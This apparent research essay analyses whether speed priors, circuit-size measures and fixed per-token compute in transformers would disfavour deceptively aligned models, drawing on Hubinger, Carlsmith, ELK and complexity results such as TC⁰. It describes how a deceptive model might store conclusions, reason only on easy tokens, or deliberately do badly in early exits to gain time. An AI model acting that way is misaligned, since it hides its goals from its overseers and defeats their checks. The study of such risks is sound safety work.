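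The two findings are compatible because a model can need more tokens to follow an instruction to lie and still be less likely to lie when it has more time to think. The second finding means that penalizing reasoning could make some models less honest, even if a fully worked-out deceptive strategy takes more computation. Both experiments used models that had already been trained to be helpful and honest, and neither measured whether training would select an honest or a deceptive model.

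### Remembering the conclusion

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger objects that a deceptive model may not have to repeat its extra reasoning. If it has a memory, it can work out once what training rewards and look up the answer afterwards. If the reasoning takes 500 steps and the lookup takes 5, a time penalty of one bit per step adds 500 bits on the first run but only 5 on each later run.

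Carlsmith replies that a conclusion stored in the weights adds to the model's length, just as the honest model's goal does. Training might even keep the conclusion "do well in training", which produces good behaviour, and discard the original goal that led to it. The model would then no longer be deceptive in the original sense.

This reply is weaker if the model writes the conclusion to an external memory. The note isn't part of the program that training selected, so it doesn't count toward the program's length, and reading it takes little time. The 2022 post acknowledges that a speed prior may stop working when a model's memory lasts from one episode to the next, because the model can spread the time spent on a thought over all of them. It therefore recommends avoiding such memory. A commenter suggests penalizing thinking time per chess move or per predicted word even when training is one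 long episode, but the penalty would still be small for a conclusion that the model only has to look up.

Hubinger's complaint that nobody knows the right balance of speed and length applies here too, because the honest model is favoured only if its extra speed outweighs its extra length. He adds that a model that itself searches for algorithms may favour short ones, whatever balance its developers chose.

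Carlsmith's estimate offers a possible answer. If deception adds far more computation than it saves in parameters, the balance doesn't have to be exact, and a moderate preference for speed is enough. But Carlsmith got that result by comparing percentages, and it doesn't hold if one step is worth only a few bits.

Hubinger also doubts that developers would accept a strong preference for speed. They build larger models because extra computation lets a network use simpler algorithms, which he expects to work better on new data. His evidence from double descent concerns the smallest models that fit their training data perfectly. Carlsmith reports a reply by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that current models don't fit their training data perfectly. Carlsmith agrees that developers could easily put models under more time pressure, but notes that some ways of doing so are close to using less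 capable models.

### A goal that is quick to compute

Penalizing runtime may also make an honest model pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how a network with limited runtime may learn a proxy goal that is faster to evaluate than the training objective.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner. This goal works well as long as the dust comes from the floor, but the robot might later find that it can collect more by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant. Suppose predicting how clean a room will be after an action takes 1,000 steps, and predicting how much dust the action will collect takes 50. Using dust as a proxy for cleanliness then saves 950 steps each time. If evaluating the goal were the robot's only computation, the saving would be about 4.3 bits under Levin complexity and 950 bits under a penalty of one bit per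 step.

A strong enough penalty could favour a model that pursues the proxy even if it performed slightly worse during training. The risk may grow in more complex environments, because they offer more possible proxies and make the true objective harder to evaluate. The risk is smaller if pursuing the proxy often conflicts with the objective during training, because the model then loses too much reward.

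The anonymous post has the same limitation. Its fast honest model pursues a goal that matches the training objective on the training data, but the author accepts that the two may differ elsewhere. A preference for speed could therefore rule out a model that deceives its developers and still select one that openly pursues the wrong goal. Developers might notice the wrong goal more easily in the open model, since it has no reason to hide it.

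### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

A similar comparison arises when people want to find out what a model knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that predicts what a camera will show in a room that contains a diamond. A second program, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer.

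Two kinds of reporter could do equally well on these cases. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor that represents the diamond and reports what that part contains. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. They give different answers if someone steals the diamond but the video still shows it in place.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe both the predictor's model of the world and the human's as Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human simulator needs a copy of the human network and a way to reason with it, so its length depends on that network but not on the size of the predictor. The translator needs only a dictionary between the two networks, which can be short if the networks are similar. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even a definition of "diamond" may be very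 long.

For time, the translator has an important advantage. The predictor has already done most of the necessary reasoning, and the translator can reuse the results. The human simulator has to reason through the human network for each question. However, a translator for a very large predictor may have to read so many variables that it becomes slower than the simulator. Some invented numbers show how the verdict could change as the predictor grows, with a human simulator that always has a million bits and takes a million steps:

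| Predictor | Translator's length in bits | Translator's steps | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 1,000 | Translator at every exchange rate |
| Medium | 3 million | 10,000 | Translator above about 2 bits per step, or 301,000 bits per doubling |
| Large | 100 million | 10 million | Human simulator at every exchange rate |

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalizing computation more promising than penalizing length. Perfect reasoning in the human network is impossible in general, so a simulator may need more and more time to improve its answers, while the translator benefits from whatever the predictor has already computed. A computation penalty therefore favors the translator only if the training questions are hard enough for this difference to matter. But both reporters might fail on some hard questions, such as one about an encrypted message, which would give the translator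 no advantage.

Translation also has to save the most time for the length it adds. A human simulator with a few shortcuts might save almost as many steps with far fewer additional bits. Hubinger considers this the main weakness of the proposal. The proposal has to penalize length to rule out lookup tables, so a sufficiently long translator can lose despite its speed.

Another proposal also counts the predictor's computation toward the reporter's runtime, up to the point where it produces the variables the reporter reads. A translator might need only an early variable that represents the diamond, whereas a human simulator needs the predicted video, which is computed later. But it may be possible to predict what a person will believe before it is possible to tell what is true. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict that belief would then finish before the translator.

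Checking answers for consistency across many situations might make simulation require more computation, since a false account has to fit all of them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suspect that some false but consistent account always exists, and that the work needed to find one might not grow with the predictor. They consider this argument far from conclusive.

The case where simulation is both shorter and faster remained an obstacle for later proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss methods that train the reporter on additional tasks to expose a human simulator. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, a disguised simulator that performs badly on those tasks could still be simpler and faster than a translator. Changing the exchange rate between length and runtime can't help then, so a solution would have to penalise something else.

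## Circuit size as a single measure of length and runtime

Any measure that adds a runtime penalty to a program's length requires choosing a relative weight for the two, and nobody knows which weight would favour safe models. Describing solutions as circuits instead of programs can avoid this choice, because the number of parts in a circuit reflects both the length of its description and the amount of computation it performs.

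### Gates, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate takes one or two bits, from the circuit's input or from earlier gates, and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

Checking whether eight bits are all 1 takes seven AND gates. The gates can form a chain, where each gate adds one more bit to the check, or a tree, where four gates each check a pair of bits and the other three combine the results. Both circuits have a size of seven, but the chain has a depth of seven and the tree has a depth of three. Size measures the total work, while depth measures how long the work takes if many gates can operate at once.

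Size is also a kind of description length. To write down a circuit with s gates and n input bits, we can list the type of each gate and the two places its inputs come from. There are 16 types of two-input gate, so the type takes 4 bits, and the whole list takes about

s × (2 log(s + n) + 4)

bits. For 1,000 gates and 24 inputs, that is about 24,000 bits.

In 1949 Claude Shannon used a similar count to prove that almost all functions need large circuits. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits has a truth table of 2^20 entries, or about 1.05 million bits. A circuit with 30,000 gates can be described in about 1.01 million bits, so there are far too few such circuits to compute all the functions.

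Circuit depth counts only the gates on the longest path, so it doesn't measure length as circuit size does. If one task in a set requires a chain of 500 gates, the parts of the circuit that handle the other tasks can be up to 500 gates deep and any width without adding to the total depth.

### Why loops have to be unrolled

A program can run one instruction a million times, but a circuit uses each gate only once per input. If a step takes 50 gates and a program repeats it 1,000 times, the equivalent circuit needs 50,000 gates. Extra runtime therefore makes the circuit's description longer.

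The simplest way to turn t steps of a Turing machine into a circuit is to lay out a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell the machine could reach. This takes on the order of t² gates. It is wasteful because the machine changes only one cell per step, but which cell it changes may depend on the input. A better construction first rewrites the machine so that it moves through memory in the same order whatever the input. The rewritten machine takes about log t times as many steps, but each step needs only a fixed number of gates, so the circuit has about t log t gates.

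Doubling the number of steps therefore adds one bit to Levin complexity but slightly more than doubles the size of this circuit. Ignoring constant factors, a run of 2^12 steps adds 12 bits and takes about 49,000 gates, while a run of 2^40 steps adds 40 bits and takes about 44 trillion gates.

This changes the ranking of the maze programs. If each bit in the table of routes takes one gate, the table for 200 mazes has 10,000 gates, compared with about 49,000 for breadth-first search. Breadth-first search had the lower total when each step counted as one bit, but the table has the lower total when we count gates. Each new maze adds 40 gates to the table, so it stays smaller up to about 1,200 mazes. If each step of the search took ten times as many gates, the table would stay smaller up to about 12,000 mazes.

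A large table adds more to the runtime of a circuit than to that of a program on an ordinary computer. A program can store a million entries and look at only a few of them, so the rest add to its length but hardly to its runtime. A circuit needs gates for every entry and evaluates them all each time. It also can't stop early on an easy input, so its average runtime equals its worst case.

### A measure without an exchange rate

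Runtime alone can't define a probability distribution over programs, because code that never runs takes no time. Circuit size doesn't have this problem, because unused gates still count towards it. For a given number of inputs, there are finitely many circuits of each size, so we can give all circuits with s gates a combined weight of 2^(−s) and divide it equally among them. The weights then add up to 1, and a smaller circuit always has more weight than a larger one.

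In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger considers circuit size the best answer to the complaint that speed priors need tuning. Circuit size still sets an exchange rate between length and runtime, but the rate follows from how circuits work rather than from a developer's choice. Hubinger sees no clear reason why this balance should favour honest models, and no strong reason why it shouldn't.

In the invented example, the simple deceptive model stored 450 fewer bits than the honest one but took 5,510 steps instead of 5,010. By the t log t formula, the extra 500 steps add about 6,900 gates, so the honest model is much smaller if each stored bit takes one gate. The deceptive model would be smaller only if its extra reasoning took fewer than about 33 steps. In Carlsmith's example, ten extra steps in a run of 10,000 would add about 150 gates. He estimates that a simpler goal saves between 50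 and a million parameters, so the added gates exceed his lower estimate but are far below his upper one.

The choice of gates also affects circuit size, but only by a constant factor. Any two-input gate can be built from at most four AND, OR and NOT gates, so switching to these three types makes a circuit at most four times as large. As with the choice of programming language, this could reverse a comparison only if the sizes are close.

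If secure cryptography exists, no fast algorithm can find the smallest circuit for every function, even from the complete truth table. A practical training method could therefore at best favour small circuits, without guaranteeing that it finds the smallest.

### Can the smallest circuit have goals of its own?

Christiano asked in *Open question* (2018) whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". He meant a system that pursues its own goals and performs well only because doing so currently serves those goals. A deceptively aligned model is an example.

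Christiano was fairly convinced that the Solomonoff prior has this problem, because it allows programs unlimited computation. He suspected that selecting only for efficiency would avoid it. If a circuit uses gates to work out whether it should predict well, and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict well. The smaller circuit would also have no way to decide later against predicting well.

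This intuition is hard to prove. Nobody has precisely defined a daemon, and its reasoning may be hard to separate from the useful computation. In the extreme case, cryptography could scramble the circuit so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could extract a smaller one. A proof would then have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it.

Commenters on the post also suggested cases that the intuition doesn't cover:

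- The smallest circuit that matches human success in some environment might, like humans, pursue convenient proxy goals such as food and friendship, and keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer help.
- Suppose a circuit has to predict what a person will say after thinking for any given number of minutes, up to an hour. It could save gates by always simulating the full hour. If the person decides to give the same answer at every time on all training inputs, the smaller circuit makes no mistakes in training. On other inputs, the simulated person could use the extra time to give a different answer.

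In the first case, the goal saves computation, so removing it wouldn't make the circuit smaller. In the second, the task already involves a person with goals, and some would say the circuit only does what its developers asked for.

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of part of their 2019 paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made the stronger conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a goal-pursuing solution, harmful or not. They called the conjecture speculative and based it on their hypothesis that a runtime penalty disfavours search.

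The maze figures are evidence against the conjecture's claim about size. With several thousand mazes, breadth-first search takes fewer gates than a table. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because a third circuit, containing no search, might be smaller than both. But the conjecture is true only if such a circuit exists for every problem.

### Hubinger's conditional proof

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, also from 2019, Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit for a task can behave deceptively. His argument is about circuits that learn. It treats a task as a set of situations, a set of possible actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The proof has two assumptions and three further steps:

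1. Take a set of tasks and a required average score. Assume that the smallest circuit that reaches this score works by searching for a good policy for whichever task it faces and then running that policy.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Join all the tasks into one. The joint task picks one of the original tasks at random, with equal probability, and then continues exactly as that task would.
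4. A circuit's expected score on the joint task equals its average score on the original ones. If it scores 10, 8, 6 and 4 on four tasks, both figures are 7. The same circuits therefore reach the required score, and the smallest of them is the same as before.
5. This circuit runs a deceptive policy whenever the joint task picks the bad case. There is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

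The smallest circuit for the bad case alone might be harmless, since it could have a good policy built in. A circuit for the joint task has to handle every case, and by assumption the smallest one that does so searches for policies as needed.

The last three steps are simple, so the conclusion depends on the two assumptions. Hubinger supports the first with tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". People use machine learning for such tasks, and he finds it plausible that the smallest circuit for them would too.

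His support for the second assumption is that the fastest way to search for a model need not find the fastest model. Suppose a search tries n candidates. Each takes g steps to generate, r steps to run on the examples and c steps to score, and running the winner on the actual input takes R steps. The total is

n × (g + r + c) + R

With 1,000 candidates, g = 10, r = 100, c = 5 and R = 100, the search takes 115,000 steps and the final run only 100. A winner that runs twice as fast would save 50 steps, but trying one more candidate to find it would take 115. Fast candidates have some advantage because they are quicker to test, but searching much longer for the fastest one is rarely worthwhile. That would change if the circuit had to run the winner 10,000 times, since the final runs would take a million steps.

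Hubinger expects a fast search to settle on models that are easy to reach, which he thinks will often be simple. If simple models are often deceptive, the smallest circuit could end up running a deceptive one. This could happen even if the circuit itself has no hidden goal and only searches for a policy that solves the task, because its search method could favor deceptive models.

Hubinger concludes that penalizing runtime might be part of a way to prevent deception but can't be all of it.

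### Would the smallest circuit really search?

One commenter on the post found the first assumption strange. People use machine learning because they can't write an image classifier by hand, but a circuit with the right policy built in would be faster than one that has to search for it. Selecting for speed should remove the search for the same reason it removes deceptive reasoning. With several tasks, the circuit could identify the current one and run the stored policy for it.

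Hubinger replied that this works only for small sets of tasks. Each stored policy needs its own gates, while one learning procedure can serve any number of tasks. If each policy takes 1,000 gates and a learning procedure takes 10 million, storing the policies takes fewer gates only when there are fewer than 10,000 tasks. Just thirty images, each with one of two labels, give about a billion different training sets. Hubinger's other example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. He doubts that any table of answers could beat gradient descent if the set of functions is large enough.

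The commenter agreed that a plain table would lose on an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected the best solution to be a combination of very good heuristics. He had also argued that circuit size and runtime are much the same, because a machine that simulates a circuit one gate at a time has a runtime proportional to the circuit's size. He later withdrew this argument because the two measures agreeing on one machine doesn't show that they usually agree.

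A circuit can also learn without searching for a model. It could classify a new image by comparing it with each of the 30 examples and copying the label of the closest one. Such a circuit would learn from any training set without ever building or running a separate model that could deceive anyone. The first assumption therefore requires tasks on which such direct methods perform too poorly or take too many gates.

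Another commenter pointed out that the proof uses no properties of deception, so it works for any type of behaviour, good or bad. It also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit performs a search. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks behaves in some way on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit also behaves that way. The converse is trivial, since a set can contain just one task, so asking whether the behaviour can occur for a set of tasks is equivalent to asking whether it can occur for a single task. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than he had presented it, and said he included the search to explain why a deceptive case might exist.

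### Attempts to pass on the preference for speed

The argument would fail if the circuit's inner search also favoured small circuits. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". Ideally, the search that scores best under some weighting of length and runtime would use the same weighting internally. Researchers have tried several ways to achieve this, with little success.

A toy version considers searches that keep adding new programs to a list and run everything on the list side by side. Such a search roughly selects the program with the lowest value of

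a × runtime + b × 2^length

where a and b depend on how often it adds programs. The hope was to find a ratio of a to b for which the best search uses that same ratio. But the search's own length jumps unpredictably as the ratio changes. The ratio 50/100 takes about one bit to store, because it reduces to 1/2, whereas 50/101 takes about 12. A tiny change in the weighting can therefore make a very different search the best one, and many of the theorems that guarantee a stable solution don't apply to such jumps.

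Another idea is to require every gate to send its output to only one other gate. Different tasks then can't share gates, so the smallest circuit for all of them should consist of the smallest circuit for each, although nobody has proved this formally. But the circuit also has to recompute a result every time it needs it. If a computation has 20 stages and each uses the previous result twice, the first stage needs 2^19 copies, or about half a million. This requirement would probably make circuits too large for anything but simple tasks.

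Developers could also give a network a tool that tests candidate models and returns their scores, using few of the network's own steps. If most of the search took none of those steps, the runtime of the final model would matter more. In the example above, removing the steps for testing and scoring would reduce the search from 115,000 steps to 10,000, but the final run would still account for only 1% of the total. The remaining search steps would go to generating candidates, so the search would favour models that are easy to generate, which are probably simple ones. The network might also disguise unrelated computations as tests so that the tool runs them, saving the network steps.

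A more direct approach would let the network either answer or write a learning procedure, and penalize only the runtime of whatever finally produces the answer. But a network that sees the input can work out the answer first, then write a procedure that returns it in almost no time. If the network doesn't see the input, it can't adapt the procedure to the task.

One response to Hubinger's argument depends on finding a safe way to search for models that works as well as the unsafe ways. If the people who evaluate a network's predictions knew of such a method, they would trust a prediction less when it came from an unsafe search, and training on their judgements would encourage the network to use the safe method.

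### Does learning to learn favour simple models?

Hubinger's case for the second assumption relies on fast learning procedures favouring simple models. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested a related claim about meta-training, in which a network practises on many tasks until its starting weights let it learn new ones from little data. Earlier researchers had concluded that meta-training on mostly simple tasks makes a network favour simple solutions.

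The tasks were artificial languages, such as strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Goodale and colleagues generated 5,000 languages with description lengths spread evenly between 0 and 100 bits. They varied whether meta-training used mostly simple or mostly complex languages. If meta-training teaches a preference for simplicity, training on complex languages should have led to worse results on later tasks, but it didn't.

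They also meta-trained networks on one language at a time, using strings of length 1 to 10 for learning and 11 to 20 for testing. A single language could help as much as all 5,000, as long as it required a useful mechanism such as a counter. The benefit disappeared when they switched to a type of network that can't learn to count. They concluded that meta-training gives a network reusable mechanisms, which later training can easily find and build on.

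This fits Hubinger's view that learning favours models that are easy to reach, but it weakens his inference that such models are simple. Repeating "ab" and writing equal numbers of a's and b's have descriptions of similar length, but only the second requires counting. The second may also be easy to learn for a network that already has a counter.

The evidence is indirect because the experiments used small networks without a runtime penalty, and gradient descent did the later learning, whereas Hubinger's argument concerns a search that the circuit itself carries out. If such a search also builds on existing mechanisms, the models it finds will depend on the tasks that shaped the circuit, and their short length would no longer be a reason to expect them to be deceptive.

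## Whether fixed compute per token is a runtime bound

Like a circuit, a transformer goes through the same steps for an easy token as for a hard one. This fixed amount of computation limits what the network can compute for a single token, but the network gains nothing directly by computing less than the limit. Fixed compute therefore doesn't automatically supply the runtime penalty that several arguments about goals and deception rely on.

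### Counting the operations in one forward pass

EleutherAI's *transformer math* estimates that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, because nearly every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Attention adds more operations because it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The formulas in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* imply that, in a network of typical proportions, attention needs T/(8D) times as many operations as the weights do, where T is the number of tokens in the context and D is the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token.

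Suppose a network has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Each layer then has 16 × 4,096² parameters, about 268 million, and the whole network has 8.6 billion. The computation for one new token depends on how much text comes before it:

| Tokens in context | Operations on weights | Operations for attention | Total | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.2 billion | 0.5 billion | 17.7 billion | 2,400 |
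| 32,768 | 17.2 billion | 17.2 billion | 34.4 billion | 2,560 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.2 billion | 524 billion | 541 billion | 2,720 |

Compute per token is therefore only roughly fixed. It doesn't depend on how hard the token is, but it grows with the length of the context. Developers can slow this growth by compressing what the network stores about earlier text. DeepSeek (2026) reports that with a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor V3.2, even though it uses more parameters for each token.

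### Total work and serial depth

The last column gives the serial depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. It uses a formula from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and S tokens of context, the depth is about

L × (4 log d + log S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. The logarithms come from adding up long lists of numbers. Like the tree of AND gates in the previous section, a tree of additions is shallow, and it can sum 4,096 numbers in 12 rounds. In the table, the total work grows about 31-fold from the shortest context to the longest, while the depth grows by only 13%.

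In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated by hand that Google's Gemma 3 27B has a depth of at most 11,662. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available reasoning model above 17,000, and little growth over recent years. The 10,000 serial steps in Carlsmith's estimate are within this range. But each step of depth is a single addition or multiplication, and a layer in the example contains about 75 to 85 of them. A useful step of reasoning, such as following one corridor of a maze, probably takes at least a layer, so there is room for a few dozen in a row.

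The measure can also overcount. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to long chains of very small computations and consider it a flaw in their definition. DeepSeek describes one such chain, in which the network rescales the columns and rows of a small matrix 20 times in a row.

### The TC⁰ theorem

Complexity theory describes how the limit on depth affects what a transformer can compute as its input grows. The circuits in the previous section had gates with at most two inputs. Here a gate may have any number of inputs, so one AND gate can check whether a million bits are all 1. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length n and a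 number of gates at most polynomial in n.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numbers have on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, log n is about 20, which is comparable to the 16 or 32 bits that many networks use. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages values from up to n positions, which majority gates can do at constant depth. Each layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, and stacking a fixed number of them keeps the depth constant.

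The theorem also requires that one simple program can generate the circuits for all input lengths. Without this condition, the circuits could store arbitrary answers, even to questions that no program can decide. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) strengthened the result by showing that an even more limited program can generate the circuits.

If the number of bits of precision stays constant as the input grows, transformers fall into the smaller class AC⁰, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. AC⁰ circuits have no majority gates and can't determine whether most of their input bits are 1. Raising the precision above the assumed level doesn't take transformers out of TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves this for levels far beyond what anyone could use in practice.

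*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers with filler symbols appended to their input, which give them more positions to compute with in parallel. It finds that with logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Greater width or precision doesn't change this, but letting the number of layers grow with the input does.

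Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from the same parallelism that lets developers train transformers on huge amounts of text. During training, the computation for many positions can run at the same time. Any other design that is equally easy to run in parallel would probably have a similar limit.

### What the theorem rules out

If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time, then no fixed-depth transformer can decide in a single pass, for inputs of every length, whether a given grammar generates a given sentence. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. Merrill and Sabharwal also list a general form of AI planning among the problems that these transformers cannot solve in a single pass. That result does not depend on an unproved assumption, because the problem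 can require far more memory than any computation in TC⁰.

These results don't determine what a particular model can do with a particular input. The theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow longer, and it treats 4 layers and 400 layers alike, since both are fixed numbers. Every real model also has a longest possible input, and a large enough circuit could store the answers for all inputs up to that length. The theorem doesn't specify a length at which transformers must start to fail, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that they may solve the excluded problems easily when the input length n is small.

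Experiments can find that length for small networks. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a task like tracking cups as someone rearranges them. One version has five cups and 60 permitted rearrangements, and the network has to work out the combined effect of a list of rearrangements. Under a standard but unproved assumption about TC⁰, no fixed-depth transformer can do better than guessing once the list is long enough, and a guess is right one time in 60.

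Networks that had to answer directly did well on short lists, but their performance collapsed to the predicted level as the lists grew. The number of moves a network could follow levelled off at a value that rose with its number of layers. Networks that wrote down the running result after each move solved lists of every length tested, but they used one forward pass per move.

### Search in a few dozen layers

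A single forward pass can't run a long serial search. The breadth-first maze program took 4,096 steps, and if each step takes one layer and depends on the previous one, the 32-layer network is far too shallow. Blind search requires too many operations. The network could try all the routes in parallel, but there are about 1.1 trillion of them, and it performs only 17.7 billion operations per token.

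Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly expect a network of limited depth to struggle with extensive planning in one forward pass, because under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some standard planning problems with uncertain outcomes.

But other search methods are faster when many operations can happen at once. Suppose the maze has 1,000 junctions and the exit is about 40 corridors away. A network could first record which junctions are one corridor apart. It could then find all pairs at most two corridors apart by looking for a junction in the middle, and use these to find all pairs at most four apart. The distance doubles each round, so six rounds cover 64 corridors. Each round takes a billion checks, because there are a million pairs and a thousand possible middle junctions for each. The whole search takes about six billion checks, far more than breadth-first search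 needs, but it needs only six consecutive rounds to do them.

On these rough figures, the search fits within both limits. More generally, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers whose number of layers grows in proportion to log n can determine whether a path connects two points in a graph. Under standard conjectures, fixed-depth transformers can't do this for graphs of all sizes. Going from a thousand junctions to a million only doubles log n. So the limit on depth rules out searches in which each step depends on the result of the one before, but it doesn't rule out goal pursuit altogether. The proof doesn't show whether training finds such parallel methods.

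### A cap charges nothing below the limit

The fixed number of layers caps a network's runtime per token but doesn't favor computations that need fewer layers. If a 32-layer network could do its task in 20 layers, the other 12 would still run. They might pass their input along unchanged or do something unrelated, but the forward pass would take the same time and number of operations either way. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures the network's errors and includes no reward for idle layers.

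A 32-layer network can fit either a deceptive model that needs 25 layers or an honest one that needs 20. The fixed depth therefore doesn't penalize the deceptive model's slower reasoning, as in the earlier example where a loose cap allowed both.

A cap can nevertheless act like a price when a network has better uses for its computation. Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. For a network, let ℓ(C) be the lowest loss it can reach when C units of computation go to the task. The shadow price of computation is

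μ = −dℓ/dC

which is the amount by which one more unit would reduce the loss. If the network spends c units on something else, its loss rises by about μ × c. When the extra computation wouldn't improve the task anyway, μ is zero and the other activity is free.

Suppose the lowest loss a network can reach on hard tokens with k layers is 1 + 3.2/k. With all 32 layers, the loss is 1.1. If the network uses one of those layers to reason about training, 31 remain for prediction and the loss rises to about 1.1032. On easy tokens, suppose the loss stops falling after five layers, so the same reasoning doesn't increase it. If a tenth of all tokens are hard, a network that does this reasoning on every token has an average loss about 0.00032 higher than one that never does it.

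In a network with only eight layers, giving one up would raise the loss on hard tokens by about 0.057, which is 18 times as much as in the deeper network. If each additional layer helps less than the one before, as in this formula, the implicit penalty on extra reasoning weakens as networks get deeper.

Parameters have a shadow price too, and the ratio of the two shadow prices is the exchange rate between length and runtime. Suppose a million free parameters would reduce the average loss by 0.001. Using one layer for extra reasoning on every token would then raise the loss by as much as removing 320,000 parameters. Carlsmith estimated that a simpler goal saves between 50 and a million parameters. The honest model would do better if the saving were 50 parameters, and the deceptive model would if it were a million. If the deceptive model does its extra reasoning only on easy tokens, that reasoning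 doesn't raise the loss, so any saving in parameters is enough for it to do better.

This quantifies what Carlsmith's comparison of percentages assumed. It also provides a test of Vendrov's claim that search takes capacity away from better stored policies, which holds only where that capacity has a positive shadow price. Nobody has measured these shadow prices for the kinds of reasoning in question. One could estimate them by removing or reserving part of a network and retraining it, but the estimates would depend on the network, the data and the length of training.

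Even if the extra reasoning adds no runtime, it uses weights that could have stored something useful for hard tokens, because the same weights are present on every token. The network therefore loses some capacity unless those weights can also do useful work on hard tokens.

### Easy tokens and average runtime

*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) distinguishes preferring programs with a low maximum runtime from preferring programs with a low average runtime. A limit on maximum runtime does not rule out a model that misbehaves only on easy inputs, which leave computation to spare.

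To see the difference, suppose again that 90% of tokens are easy and need 5 layers, while the rest need 32. An honest model uses only what it needs. A deceptive one does six layers of extra reasoning, but only on easy tokens:

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Layers used on easy tokens | 5 | 11 |
| Layers used on hard tokens | 32 | 32 |
| Maximum | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.1 |

The maximum is the same for both models, so any cap that excludes the deceptive one also excludes the honest one. A penalty of one bit per layer, applied to the average, would add 5.4 bits to the deceptive model's score. Levin complexity, with the average as its runtime, would add only about 0.8 bits.

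Ordinary training implements the version based on the maximum. Colognese describes a direct way to tighten it by training a small network first, then slightly larger ones until the results are good enough, but rejects this as uncompetitive because developers would have to retrain the network every time.

Penalizing average runtime requires a network that can stop early. In early exiting, developers attach an output to each of several intermediate layers and reward the network for answering at an early one. The size of that reward is hard to choose. If the reward is too small, the network keeps using all its layers, and if it is too large, the network stops before solving the task. Colognese also warns that an already deceptive model might deliberately do badly in the early layers to get more time.

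Spare capacity on easy tokens may also have better uses than deception. Attention makes intermediate results from earlier tokens available at later ones, so a network can do some of the computation for a hard token while it processes the easy tokens before it. If this reduces the loss on later tokens, capacity on easy tokens has a positive shadow price after all.

Such preparation adds total work but not serial depth. A position can read only from earlier positions in the layer below, so information passes through at most 32 layers however long the text is. Svete and colleagues' result on filler symbols is consistent with this, since the extra positions let the network do more work in parallel but leave it within TC⁰. A result can return to the first layer only through a token that the network writes and then reads again.

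### How architecture ties length to compute

An ordinary transformer, called a dense network, uses every parameter on every token. Adding a parameter therefore adds two operations per token, and developers can't increase the number of parameters or operations alone, as they can in other designs.

A mixture-of-experts network divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token. Weight sharing instead reduces the number of stored parameters without reducing the computation per token. If all 32 layers of the example network used the same weights, it would store the parameters of one layer but still perform the computation of 32.

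| Network | Parameters | Operations on weights per token | Operations per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32 layers | 8.6 billion | 17.2 billion | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 98 billion | 0.06 |
| One layer's weights used 32 times | 0.27 billion | 17.2 billion | 64 |

Developers can vary the ratio of total to active parameters widely. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) lists a series of small networks with 4.6 million active parameters each, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. As the number of experts rises, the total grows 48-fold, from 4.6 million to 222.3 million.

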